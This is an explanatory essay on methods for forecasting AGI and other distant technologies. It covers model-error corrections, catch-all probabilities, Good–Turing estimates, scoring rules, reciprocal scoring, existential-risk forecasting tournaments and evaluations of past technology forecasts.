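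Averaging works best on errors that fall in random directions. The LessWrong reply to Alexander illustrates this with a rough estimate of the number of car dealerships in the United States, made by multiplying and dividing five guesses. If each guess is off by a factor of two in a random direction, the errors partly cancel and the result is typically off by a factor of between four and five. But if one guess has no connection with reality, the result is unreliable however accurate the others are. Similarly, averaging several anchors reduces the error only if at least some of them bear on how people will build AGI.

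The forecaster still needs to adjust a combined figure for the chance that every method on the list is wrong. If the forecaster publishes the separate estimates and their weights, a reader who rejects, for example, the comparison with the brain can remove that estimate and recalculate the combined figure.

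## Allowing for what the estimate leaves out

Every first estimate depends on an argument that could be wrong and a list that could be incomplete. A forecaster can correct for both, but has to judge how large the corrections should be.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

Suppose a scientific report puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the chance of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. The scientists who wrote it may have made a mistake, and the chance of that is probably much greater than one in a billion. If X is the event, the probability a reader needs is:

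P(X) = P(X | sound) × P(sound) + P(X | unsound) × P(unsound)

The vertical bar means "if". P(X | unsound) is the fallback, the probability a person would give after learning that the argument had failed. In Ord and colleagues' example, the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The overall probability of the catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

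Forecasts of new technologies usually rest on weaker arguments than this. Suppose a forecaster thinks a model has an 80 per cent chance of being sound, and would fall back on an estimate of 15 per cent if it were not.

- If the model gives 2 per cent, the corrected estimate is 0.02 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 0.2, or 4.6 per cent.
- If the model gives 95 per cent, the corrected estimate is 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 0.2, or 79 per cent.

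The correction moves each estimate a fifth of the way towards the fallback. In reply to the objection that extra uncertainty could just as well make an event less likely, Ord and colleagues agree that it could, but note that an extremely low or high estimate has almost no room to become more extreme. Applying the same two figures to Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 0.4 per cent chance of transformative AGI by 2043 would raise it to 3.3 per cent.

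Ord and colleagues recommend checking an argument's theory, model and calculations separately, because each can fail by itself. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. His theory was inadequate because nobody then knew about radioactivity, which supplies extra heat. The American physicists who tested a hydrogen bomb in 1954 had an adequate theory, but their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium. They expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. NASA lost a spacecraft at Mars in 1999 through a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric ones.

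Small chances of error add up when an argument has many steps. One safety study of a particle collider put the chance of disaster below two in a billion per year, in an argument of about 30 steps. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the whole argument would have a 0.3 per cent chance of being flawed. Technology forecasters can't expect to do nearly as well. A forecast with ten assumptions, each 98 per cent likely to be good enough, has an 82 per cent chance of being sound.

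Ord and colleagues only require a model to be accurate enough for its purpose. Ajeya Cotra's mistake about algorithms, for example, matters a lot if someone uses her 2020 model to estimate the chance of transformative AI by 2035, but much less if they use it to estimate the chance by 2100.

### Where the fallback comes from

Ord and colleagues consider the fallback the hardest number in the formula to estimate. It also has the largest proportional effect on the lowest estimates. If the fallback is 1 per cent instead of 15, the model's 2 per cent estimate becomes 1.8 per cent, and if it is 50 per cent, the estimate becomes 11.6 per cent. Raising the fallback from 1 to 50 per cent moves the corrected 95 per cent estimate only from 76 to 86 per cent.

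A forecaster who doubts a model can fall back on the base rate they would have used without it, or on the view of well-informed people who reject it. Either is useful only if it doesn't repeat the mistake the forecaster is worried about. For example, someone who doubts that computing power determines when AGI will arrive gains nothing by falling back on another forecast based on computing power.

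The fallback also has to suit the question. A forecaster who used a fallback of 15 per cent for every technology would give a crewed ship a 3 per cent chance of reaching another star by 2036, even if the model put the chance at zero. That is hardly more believable than the 7.5 per cent from Laplace's rule.

A second, independent argument can make the fallback less of a guess. Physicists assessing the Large Hadron Collider argued that any tiny black holes it made would evaporate at once. They also argued that if it could make black holes that lasted, cosmic rays would have been making similar ones in dense stars for a very long time. Any kind able to destroy the Earth quickly would have destroyed those stars, which still exist. Similarly, a forecaster of AGI can base the fallback on an estimate of how likely another route is to succeed if present methods stall.

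### Something not on the list

A forecaster who has listed several paths to a technology can reserve some probability for "something not on my list". The philosopher Abner Shimony called this extra possibility the catch-all in 1970. Its probability is hard to update when new evidence comes in.

To apply Bayes' rule, a forecaster needs to know how likely the evidence would be under each possibility. Suppose, purely for illustration, that someone is considering which approach will produce the first AGI. They give 50 per cent to larger versions of today's systems, 30 per cent to a design built around an internal model of the world, and 20 per cent to the catch-all. An experiment then has a surprising result. It had a 10 per cent chance of happening if larger systems are the answer and a 30 per cent chance if the new design is. The updated credences depend on how likely the result was under the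 catch-all:

| Approach | Before | After, if the result had a 10% chance under the catch-all | After, if it had a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger versions of today's systems | 50% | 31% | 16% |
| Design with a model of the world | 30% | 56% | 28% |
| Something else | 20% | 13% | 56% |

Nobody can say which column is right, because the catch-all consists of ideas nobody has had. Salmon (1990), in *The Appraisal of Theories*, called the question "utterly intractable", since answering it would require predicting the future of science. His solution was to compare only the theories people have proposed. In both columns, the new design ends up 1.8 times as likely as larger systems, so we can tell which listed approach is more likely without knowing anything about the catch-all.

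Comparing theories with one another is often enough for a scientist choosing between them, but the comparison can mislead when the list is short. Galileo saw Venus go through a full set of phases, which Ptolemy's system ruled out. Both Copernicus's system and Tycho Brahe's, in which the planets orbit the Sun and the Sun orbits the Earth, required those phases, so anyone who had compared only Copernicus with Ptolemy would have wrongly thought the matter settled. Forecasters have a further problem, because knowing how much more likely one path is than another doesn't tell them whether either will work by 2040.

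Statisticians argued about this decades ago. *The “catch-all” factor*, a 2017 blog post, reprints part of a discussion in which Dennis Lindley was content to reserve a probability of ε, of any size below one, for other hypotheses. George Barnard replied that all the other probabilities then depended on ε, which could be anything up to 1. He also remarked that "choice of letter has an emotional significance"; mathematicians normally use ε for something tiny. Barnard thought a "something else" hypothesis quite workable if a person could honestly consider it rather improbable, but many forecasters can't honestly do that for a technology with no known path.

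Some philosophers doubt that the catch-all makes sense. Steele and Stefánsson argue in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* that to understand "everything else", a person would need some grasp of the complete set of possibilities, including those they can't describe. This is a serious problem for someone trying to cover all future theories of physics, but less serious for a question with a good resolution rule. A judge could decide whether "An AGI exists by 2040, and its makers used none of the approaches on my list" had come true, even though it leaves the approach unspecified.

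Steele and Stefánsson also mention a proposal by the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin to base the size of the catch-all on a person's past experience of overlooking things. A forecaster who checked 40 old lists of possible outcomes and found that 6 omitted what happened could start with 15 per cent. This is reasonable if the old questions were about as hard as the new one, but most people's old lists concern much easier questions than those about AGI.

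### Estimating how much is still unseen

If the record consists of many similar cases, a forecaster can use it to estimate the chance that the next case will be of a new kind. The Good–Turing estimate of this chance is the share of cases so far whose kind has appeared exactly once. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) traces the method to work by Alan Turing and I. J. Good at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, in the 1940s.

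Suppose an engineer records the main cause of delay in each of 50 late tunnel projects. Flooding caused 15 of the delays, unexpected rock 12, gaps in funding 9, broken machinery 5 and strikes 3. The remaining 6 projects each had a cause that no other project shared, such as an unexploded bomb or a buried temple. The chance that the next delay will have a cause not yet on the list is therefore about 6/50, or 12 per cent.

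If the engineer removes one of the 50 projects at random, there is a 6 in 50 chance that its cause appears in none of the other 49, because 6 of the projects have a unique cause. The next project is in much the same position relative to all 50, so the chance that its cause will be new is about the same.

With few cases, the estimate can change a lot by luck. Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026), in *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, give an example in which a language model was asked 15 times which oil producer is a close ally of the United States. The answers fell into six groups, three of which appeared only once, so the estimated chance of a new answer was 3/15, or 20 per cent. This was close to the 21 per cent they took as the true figure, but one more or one fewer unique answer would have made the estimate 27 or 13 per cent. Even with 50 cases, a bound in *Minimax Risk for Missing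 Mass Estimation* (2017) implies that the typical error can be as large as 11 percentage points.

The estimate also depends on how finely someone sorts the cases. If the engineer counted the bomb and the temple together as "buried objects", only 4 unique causes would remain and the estimate would fall to 8 per cent.

The method assumes that the cases are independent draws from one unchanging source. If tunnellers switch to a new kind of machine or start digging under much deeper water, the old causes of delay may no longer be representative. A better formula can't remove the need for assumptions. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) reports a proof that no estimator of the unseen share is reliable for every possible source.

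No one has built an AGI or a crewed starship, so there are no draws to count. After the first AGI, the record would still contain only one case of one kind, and the formula would give a 100 per cent chance that the next AGI will be of a different kind. Good–Turing is more useful for parts of the problem that people have met many times, such as what delays data centre construction or makes rocket engines fail in tests.

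### Hearing of a new possibility

When somebody thinks of a new path, forecasters have to give it some probability by lowering credences that already add up to 100 per cent. Ordinary Bayesian updating doesn't cover this, because it only moves probability between possibilities they had already considered. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) uses the example of Columbus, who could have worried about sinking or turning back but could not have listed the discovery of a new continent as a possible outcome.

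Their rule is to take the new possibility's probability from the old ones proportionally, so that the ratios between the old ones don't change. Suppose a forecaster gives path A 60 per cent and path B 40 per cent, then hears of path C and decides it deserves 25 per cent. A falls to 45 per cent and B to 30, which keeps the ratio at 3 to 2. The forecaster still has to choose the 25 per cent, because the rule doesn't fully determine the new probabilities, as Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021) emphasise in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*.

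Steele and Stefánsson accept the rule in many cases but deny that rational people must always follow it. In one of their counterexamples, you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when she said she was working late. You conclude that they are having an affair rather than just being friends. Then someone suggests that they might be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which had not occurred to you. It is now rational to consider an affair less likely compared with friendship than you did before, which changes the ratio between the probabilities of two old possibilities.

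The same thing could happen with starships. Suppose a forecaster compares a fusion rocket with a light sail pushed by lasers from home. The sail looks less promising, partly because there is no laser at the other star to slow it down. The forecaster then learns that a large magnetic field might brake a ship against the thin gas around the star. This would remove one of the sail's main disadvantages, whereas the rocket could already brake with its own engine, so the sail's chances should improve relative to the rocket's.

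Defenders of the rule can say that in such cases the person first adds the new possibility, keeping the old ratios, and then changes the ratios because of what the possibility implies. Steele and Stefánsson find this artificial, since the person gets no further evidence between the two steps. In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) responds to other counterexamples from the philosopher Anna Mahtani by separating a revision of what someone is aware of from the extension of their beliefs to cover it. The dispute matters little for practical forecasting, because a forecaster can start with the old ratios and then ask whether the new idea makes some of the old paths more likely relative to others.

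Someone who has reserved a catch-all can take the new path's share from it and leave the listed paths alone. But they shouldn't automatically shrink the catch-all, because if one good path was missing from the list, others may be too. In the tunnel example, if the 51st late project has yet another new cause, the estimated chance of a new cause rises from 6/50, or 12 per cent, to 7/51, or nearly 14 per cent. Karni and Vierø (2016) later extended their theory to people who expect to discover things they can't yet imagine.

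### Whether surprises delay or hasten a technology

Many forecasters add a few years to a date to allow for unknown unknowns. Good evidence supports this for ordinary projects. In 1979 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their own projects will take even when they know similar ones ran late. The Sydney Opera House, for example, opened in 1973, ten years later than planned.

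Some AI forecasters think it is a mistake to treat unknown unknowns in the same way as the planning fallacy. The planning fallacy is a bias that people can correct by looking at how long comparable projects took. Unknown unknowns include shortcuts as well as obstacles, so a forecast that allows for them should assign more probability to both very early and very late dates.

The two corrections can have opposite effects on forecasts for the near future. Suppose a forecaster's median estimate of the wait for a technology is 10 years, with an 80 per cent interval of 5 to 20 years, and the probabilities follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

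| Correction | Median wait | 80% interval | Chance within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 years | 5 to 20 years | 10% |
| Double every wait | 20 years | 10 to 40 years | 0.5% |
| Widen in both directions | 10 years | 2 to 50 years | 29% |

Widening the interval also raises the average wait from about 12 years to about 22, though the median stays at 10, because a technology can't arrive sooner than now but there is no limit to how late it can be. Unknown unknowns may therefore make a technology later on average while also making an early arrival more likely.

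Whether surprises more often delay or speed up a technology depends on how many ways there are to succeed. A builder has usually committed to one design and has to complete every part of it, so most surprises add work. Shortcuts are more likely when the question is whether anyone will build an AGI by any method, because a route the forecaster didn't list could succeed. An obstacle that blocks only one route matters less when there are others, although a shortage of chips or a worldwide ban could delay them all.

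AI has progressed more slowly than some forecasts, such as the 1955 proposal for a summer project, and faster than others, such as Cotra's. Correcting for the planning fallacy makes sense when people are forecasting their own plans, as when the head of an AI company says when it will succeed. An outsider who started from a base rate has already included the usual delays, and would count them twice by adding more years. Both kinds of forecaster should still widen their range.

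### How wide the forecasts are

Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that nobody should hold either "short" or "long" timelines for AI. Well-informed people have disagreed for years, and someone with a narrow range has to assume that most of the others are wrong. Ord's own range for transformative AI is among the widest, with a median of 2038 and an 80 per cent interval from 3 to 100 years away.

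Daniel Kokotajlo is well known for expecting advanced AI soon, but his range is also wide. In the distribution Ord describes, the most likely year is 2028, but Kokotajlo gives only a 27 per cent chance of AI matching top human experts by then. Ord reads the distribution as implying a 28 per cent chance during the current American presidential term, 35 per cent during the next, 13 per cent during the one after and 24 per cent later.

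The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026 and published the results in June as *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median forecast for the year was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. Forecasts on Metaculus's AGI questions, as listed on 26 July 2026, were much earlier, partly because forecasters there were predicting when a system would pass particular tests.

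| Forecast | What has to exist | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Ord | AI that could take over from humanity if its aims conflicted with ours, and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress | Median 2038; 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away |
| Kokotajlo | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Median 2030; 80% interval from 2027 to after 2050 |
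| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AI better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system that passes a conversation test, two written tests and a video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "general AI" | One system that passes a harder conversation test, answers expert questions, writes programs and assembles a model car | October 2032 |

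These five estimates do not all answer the same question. The Institute's median of 2050 would also be later if it allowed for AGI not arriving this century. An 80 per cent chance by 2100, with half of it before 2050, comes to roughly a 40 per cent chance by 2050. Sarma and colleagues report that rewording a survey question can move the dates by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition is fixed. They also find that people with similar training reach very different conclusions from the same evidence, so better definitions would remove only part of the spread.

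Ord suggests that mixing the distributions of three experts who disagree is a reasonable option. This is a practical way to get a wide range, but it covers only possibilities that at least one of the three took seriously. If all three rely on the same mistaken assumption, the mixture will contain it too. A reader should also check whether a published range already allows for model error before applying the formula of Ord and colleagues, to avoid correcting for it twice. Ngo's suggestion that people state whether they have adjusted their figures would make this easier to check.

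Ranges this wide are also open to the objection that they are close to no forecast at all. Ord imagines explaining Kokotajlo's distribution to a policymaker, who replies that Kokotajlo evidently has no idea when it will happen. Ord thinks this is a pretty good summary of Kokotajlo's view and his own, though it understates how much information the distribution contains. He considers it much better than "4 years", Kokotajlo's median, which nearly everyone would take to mean between three and five.

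Ord's distribution is informative because it gives about a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI within five years, which many people would consider high enough to prepare for. Someone who spread their credence evenly over the next thousand years would have a far wider range, but would give only half a per cent to the next five. That is a confident claim about the near future, even if the person meant it as an admission of ignorance. Widening a forecast is therefore not always the cautious choice, and a forecaster has to justify the probability of the near years separately.

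The objection is stronger when it comes to learning from mistakes. Ord's 80 per cent interval for the arrival of transformative AI includes both 2030 and 2120, so he could hardly be badly wrong about the date. People would have to wait decades to learn very little about how good his judgement is. They could learn more, and sooner, if he also predicted what AI systems will be able to do in a year or two.

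## Scoring long-range forecasts, and how past ones have done

Nobody can yet check a forecast of AGI in 2060, but readers may still want to judge the forecaster's skill. For weather and elections, they can do this by applying a scoring rule to a long record of past forecasts. This is harder for distant technologies, because few forecasts about them have come due, and many of those were too vague to score.

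### How a score works

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability forecast once people know the outcome. The Brier score is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower Brier scores are better. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A perfect forecast scores 0, and worse forecasts score lower.

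Suppose four forecasters say how likely a new rocket engine is to pass its test this year.

| Forecast of a pass | Brier score if it passes | Brier score if it fails | Log score if it passes | Log score if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | −0.51 | −0.92 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | −0.11 | −2.30 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −4.61 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0 | minus infinity |

Under both the Brier and logarithmic rules, forecasters can expect their best score by reporting what they believe. Someone who believes the chance is 70 per cent and says so expects a Brier score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21. Exaggerating to 90 per cent worsens the expected score to 0.25, and claiming certainty worsens it to 0.30. The rules differ most over extreme forecasts that turn out wrong. A forecaster who is certain and wrong does only slightly worse under the Brier score than one who was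 99 per cent sure, but the logarithmic penalty is infinite, so no number of later successes can make up for it.

Forecasters are well calibrated if things happen about as often as they say. *A self-governing, self-regulating system for assessing scientific predictive power* (2022) gives the example of rain, which should fall on about 20 per cent of the days for which a forecaster gives a 20 per cent chance. Calibration isn't enough to make a forecast useful. In a town where it rains one day in five, someone who says 20 per cent every morning is perfectly calibrated and has an average Brier score of 0.16. A colleague who correctly gives a 65 per cent chance on a quarter of the days and 5 per cent on the rest is also calibrated, but scores a better 0.09 and is much more useful for planning. Both need many days to show how good they are, and no forecaster can show calibration with a single prediction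 about AGI.

### Why rare events are hard to score

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that even a long record may not reveal exaggerated fears of rare disasters. Two forecasters, F and G, each forecast many events whose true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent. F knows every probability and reports it. G knows them too but never goes below 1 per cent, and so might give 1 per cent to something with a one in a million chance. For F to have a 95 per cent chance of outscoring G, each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, or about a trillion under the Brier score. The reasoning goes as follows:

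1. G makes a mistake only when the true probability is below 1 per cent, which is one event in a hundred.
2. Even then the mistake costs little. Averaged over all events, F's expected advantage is roughly 0.01², or one in ten thousand, under the logarithmic score, and 0.01³, or one in a million, under the Brier score.
3. Luck makes each forecaster's score vary from event to event, with a variance of about 0.1. The average over *N* events still has a typical error of √(0.1/*N*), which must be much smaller than F's advantage before anyone can see it.
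4. *N* therefore has to be around 1/0.01⁴, a hundred million, for the logarithmic score and 1/0.01⁶, a trillion, for the Brier score.

The numbers are this large partly because F and G forecast different events, so luck affects their scores separately. If they answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out, and about 100,000 questions would be enough under either rule. About 1,000 would be enough if every question concerned an event with a true chance below 1 per cent, although only about five of those events would happen. Narayanan and Kapoor call this kind of exaggeration "simply empirically undetectable". That is too strong for rare events that occur in large numbers, such as failures of a machine part, but it holds for human extinction, the case they care about, because nobody can collect a thousand questions that resemble it. A superb record on elections doesn't show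 whether a forecaster's 1 per cent for extinction should have been one in a million.

The thought experiment doesn't apply to larger disagreements about more likely events. If one forecaster repeatedly gives events a 30 per cent chance, another gives them 60 per cent, and the true chance is 30 per cent, the first has a 95 per cent chance of being ahead on the Brier score after about 25 shared questions. Disagreements about whether AGI will arrive by 2040 are often this large, but it is hard to find 25 independent questions that call for the same kind of judgement.

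Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring rules lead unsure forecasters to give higher estimates, because the logarithmic score heavily penalises underestimates of rare events. A forecaster who thinks 1 per cent and one in a million are equally plausible gets the best expected score by reporting the average, about 0.5 per cent, which is half the higher figure but 5,000 times the lower one.

### Grading a forecast before the outcome

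When the outcome is decades away, researchers can score forecasters on how well they predict each other's forecasts. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing forecasters with strong records into two separate teams and rewarding each person for coming close to the other team's median forecast. The idea is that the easiest way to predict the conclusions of other careful forecasters is to think carefully about the question.

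Rewarding forecasters for matching each other's answers doesn't automatically make them forecast carefully. Suppose Anna, Bob and Charlie have to say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero without doing any work, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious modelling. Each of these agreements is stable, because anyone who departs from it loses the prize. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the work, and all three expect careful work to lead to the same answer, Bob and Charlie have to do the work too.

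Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on 1,284 people recruited online, who answered ten questions on topics such as the weather, oil prices and COVID-19 cases, with outcomes less than a month away. One group competed for prizes based on Brier scores, a second for prizes based on how closely they matched a panel of superforecasters, and a control group's prizes went to random winners. On the main measure, the median errors in the first two groups were almost equal, at 0.53 and 0.52 standard deviations below the control group's average, while the control group's own median was 0.34 below it. A second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, slightly favoured the Brier group.

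The experiment shows that people will work for a prize that doesn't depend on the outcome. It reveals less about reciprocal scoring over long periods. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) also points out that participants were predicting a fixed panel of experts, which isn't quite the proposed method. In a second study, two teams of a dozen skilled forecasters estimated how various government policies would affect American deaths from COVID-19. Nobody could observe what would have happened under the policies the government didn't adopt, so that study only demonstrated how to use the method.

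Karger and colleagues admit that forecasters may do as little work as they can get away with, collude with a friend on the other team, or hide their real beliefs if they expect the other team to be biased. They may also ignore evidence they think the other team hasn't seen. Large teams help with this last problem. If each of 50 people has an independent 10 per cent chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5 per cent.

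None of these remedies helps if everyone shares the same mistake. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that extra effort makes extinction forecasts more accurate, since there is so little evidence to find. They also warn that forecasters can now start from the published medians of earlier tournaments and adjust them slightly, so their estimates would converge without becoming more accurate. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argue that the method would still be very valuable if it improved only forecasts one to five years ahead.

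Another substitute is to ask about nearer events and assume that people who predict those correctly deserve more trust about distant ones. Sarma and colleagues recommend frequent tournaments on what AI will be able to do in six to 24 months. These tournaments can soon be scored against real outcomes, but researchers still have to show that skill at predicting next year's test results carries over to predicting AGI.

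Researchers can also look for a conditional question, often called a crux, that divides the two sides of a dispute. A useful crux will resolve soon, and each side can say in advance how the answer would change its mind. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25 per cent. She thinks a certain reassuring result has a 20 per cent chance of appearing by 2030. If it did, she would lower her estimate to 6.2 per cent, and if it didn't, she would raise it to 29.7 per cent. These figures are consistent, because 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 is 25. Cruxes are hard to find, because people who expected a coming result to change their minds a lot in one direction should have changed them already.

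Readers can also mistake conditional forecasts for claims about causes. A forecaster who believes that masks save lives might still predict more COVID-19 deaths if a government requires them than if it doesn't, because governments are more likely to require masks when an epidemic is severe. Karger and colleagues avoid this problem by asking what would happen if the policy came into force immediately, whatever the circumstances.

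### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest trial of these substitutes was the 2022 tournament that produced the AI extinction estimates Narayanan and Kapoor criticised. From June to October, the Forecasting Research Institute had 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast threats to humanity such as AI, nuclear war and engineered diseases. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first forecast alone, then joined separate online teams of superforecasters or experts, and finally worked with the other group. Many spent dozens of hours on the tournament. The organisers paid bonuses for persuasive explanations and for accurately predicting other participants' forecasts.

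According to the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of *Forecasting Existential Risks*, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6 per cent chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9 and 1 per cent. The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. Participants who worried more about one threat generally worried more about the others, which suggests that their answers reflected a general outlook as well as the evidence on each threat. Those who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower chances of disaster from every source. This supports the lower figures only if people who are good at predicting others' forecasts are also good at predicting the distant future, which nobody has been able to test.

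Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that so few people changed their minds in four months of paid argument because participants mostly looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, as people may do when no outcome will soon prove them wrong. As evidence, they report that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. These people also overestimated how worried everyone else was. Some participants who commented on the announcement gave a simpler explanation, complaining of slow written exchanges, hasty notes and feedback that took more than a week to arrive, by which time one of them had forgotten the question.

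The two groups were not representative of their professions either. About 42 per cent of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about human extinction, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. One commenter noted that 51 per cent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters. The answer format may also have affected the estimates. In a separate survey, members of the public gave probabilities of extinction about a million times lower when they answered in odds instead of percentages. Experts and superforecasters are more used to small probabilities, but the organisers had not tested how much the format affected them.

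In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 people, and later published the project as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Eleven were sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and eleven were experts concerned about AI. They read, wrote and held video calls for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. This time the question covered any permanent collapse of civilisation caused by AI, as well as extinction. The sceptics' median forecast for such a catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them gave a reason from outside the project, that politicians and the public had begun to take notice after the release of GPT-4.

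Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably did not cause the disagreement. Both gave powerful AI about a 90 per cent chance of arriving by 2100, but the concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics generally assumed that the world changes slowly and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned group started from the fact that many species died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. The two groups' estimates of the chance of a broader set of terrible outcomes from AI over the next thousand years were much closer, at 30 and 40 per cent.

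One of the best cruxes they found was whether METR or a similar group would report by 2030 that AI systems had dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. For a typical pair of opponents, they expected the answer to narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Questions about economic growth and most AI abilities, which people argue about far more often, made weaker cruxes. The next few years therefore probably won't settle the argument about AI risk, although someone may still find a better question.

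By mid-2025, 38 of the original tournament's 172 questions had resolved. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and that both did far better than educated members of the public. On average, though, individual forecasters did not beat two simple formulas, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but it still didn't beat the trend formula.

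The resolved questions also allowed a first test of whether near-term skill can identify whom to trust about distant risks. It could not, because forecasters' accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on any long-run danger. But the test was weak, because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. As with F and G, such questions barely separate good forecasters from poor ones.

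### How earlier forecasts turned out

Old forecasts offer a longer record because their dates have passed. *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes how Richard Albright graded a famous list of technology forecasts that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published in 1967. *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) grades predictions that several authors made in the 1990s about the weapons and equipment of 2020. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) collects predictions of human-level AI going back to 1950.

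| Graders | Forecasts | Years ahead | Share that came true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 technical innovations | Up to 33 | About 45% |
| Kott and Perconti | Military technologies, from drones to electronic warfare | 20 to 30 | 76% or more, depending on the definition |
| Armstrong and Sotala | 95 dates for human-level AI | Most often 16 to 25 | None of the 15 they counted as already tested |

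These percentages can't be compared directly, because each depends on how bold the forecasts were and who judged them. Albright asked eight experts to rate each innovation on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What?", and counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was at least "Okay". The judges agreed about clear predictions, such as satellites that broadcast directly to homes, and disagreed about vague ones, such as new techniques for keeping fit. Nobody had asked other experts in 1967 how likely each innovation was, so we can't tell whether 45 per cent was a good result.

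The number was certainly lower than Kahn and Wiener expected. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates behind the list. Muehlhauser considered whether they meant something weaker, but found a second list of "less likely" innovations that they called even-money bets "give or take a factor of five". That gives each item on the second list a probability of between 17 and 83 per cent, so they must have thought each item on the first list more than 83 per cent likely.

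Kott and Perconti judged the military forecasts much more favourably, calling their accuracy "respectably high" in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025). Both held senior posts at the US Army Research Laboratory, which plans research decades ahead and has an interest in such forecasts being useful. Their grading may still be right, but an independent panel's would be more convincing. Armies can also help make a forecast come true by paying for the equipment it describes.

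Carie Mullins, an analyst at the consultancy BryceTech, investigated what makes technology forecasts accurate. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), a forecast had to name a technology, an event and a time frame to qualify. "Robotics will become more important" would not count, since almost anything could confirm it. This rule makes the grading fairer, but it also excludes people who made only vague forecasts, so the results may make forecasters in general look more accurate than they are.

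Fye (2013), an earlier study of the same kind that Mullins also worked on, tested nine features of forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon clearly affected accuracy. Forecasts were more accurate when they concerned nearer events or used quantitative methods. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods were best for predicting when. Combining the two to forecast AGI would require something measurable for the quantitative method to use. Forecast dates were about as likely to be too late as too early, so the record gives no general reason to add or subtract years.

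Of these forecasts, the predicted dates for AI come closest to forecasting a technology with no known path. Armstrong reduced each prediction to one year, taking the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range. Experts' dates often differed by fifty years. Of 62 expert predictions, 21 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 from non-experts. A date in that range is soon enough to make the work seem important, but the forecaster may have retired before anyone can check it. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying, but only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

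Armstrong and Sotala (2012) found that the 15 failed predictions showed much the same pattern as the rest, and took this as a sign that later forecasters were repeating old mistakes. But a prediction made in 1970 could have failed by 2012 only if it named a date within 42 years, so any collection of failures will contain mostly predictions with short waits. Someone who said "twenty years" in 2010 may still be right. The similarity between expert and non-expert predictions is better evidence, and it suggests that expertise had added little.

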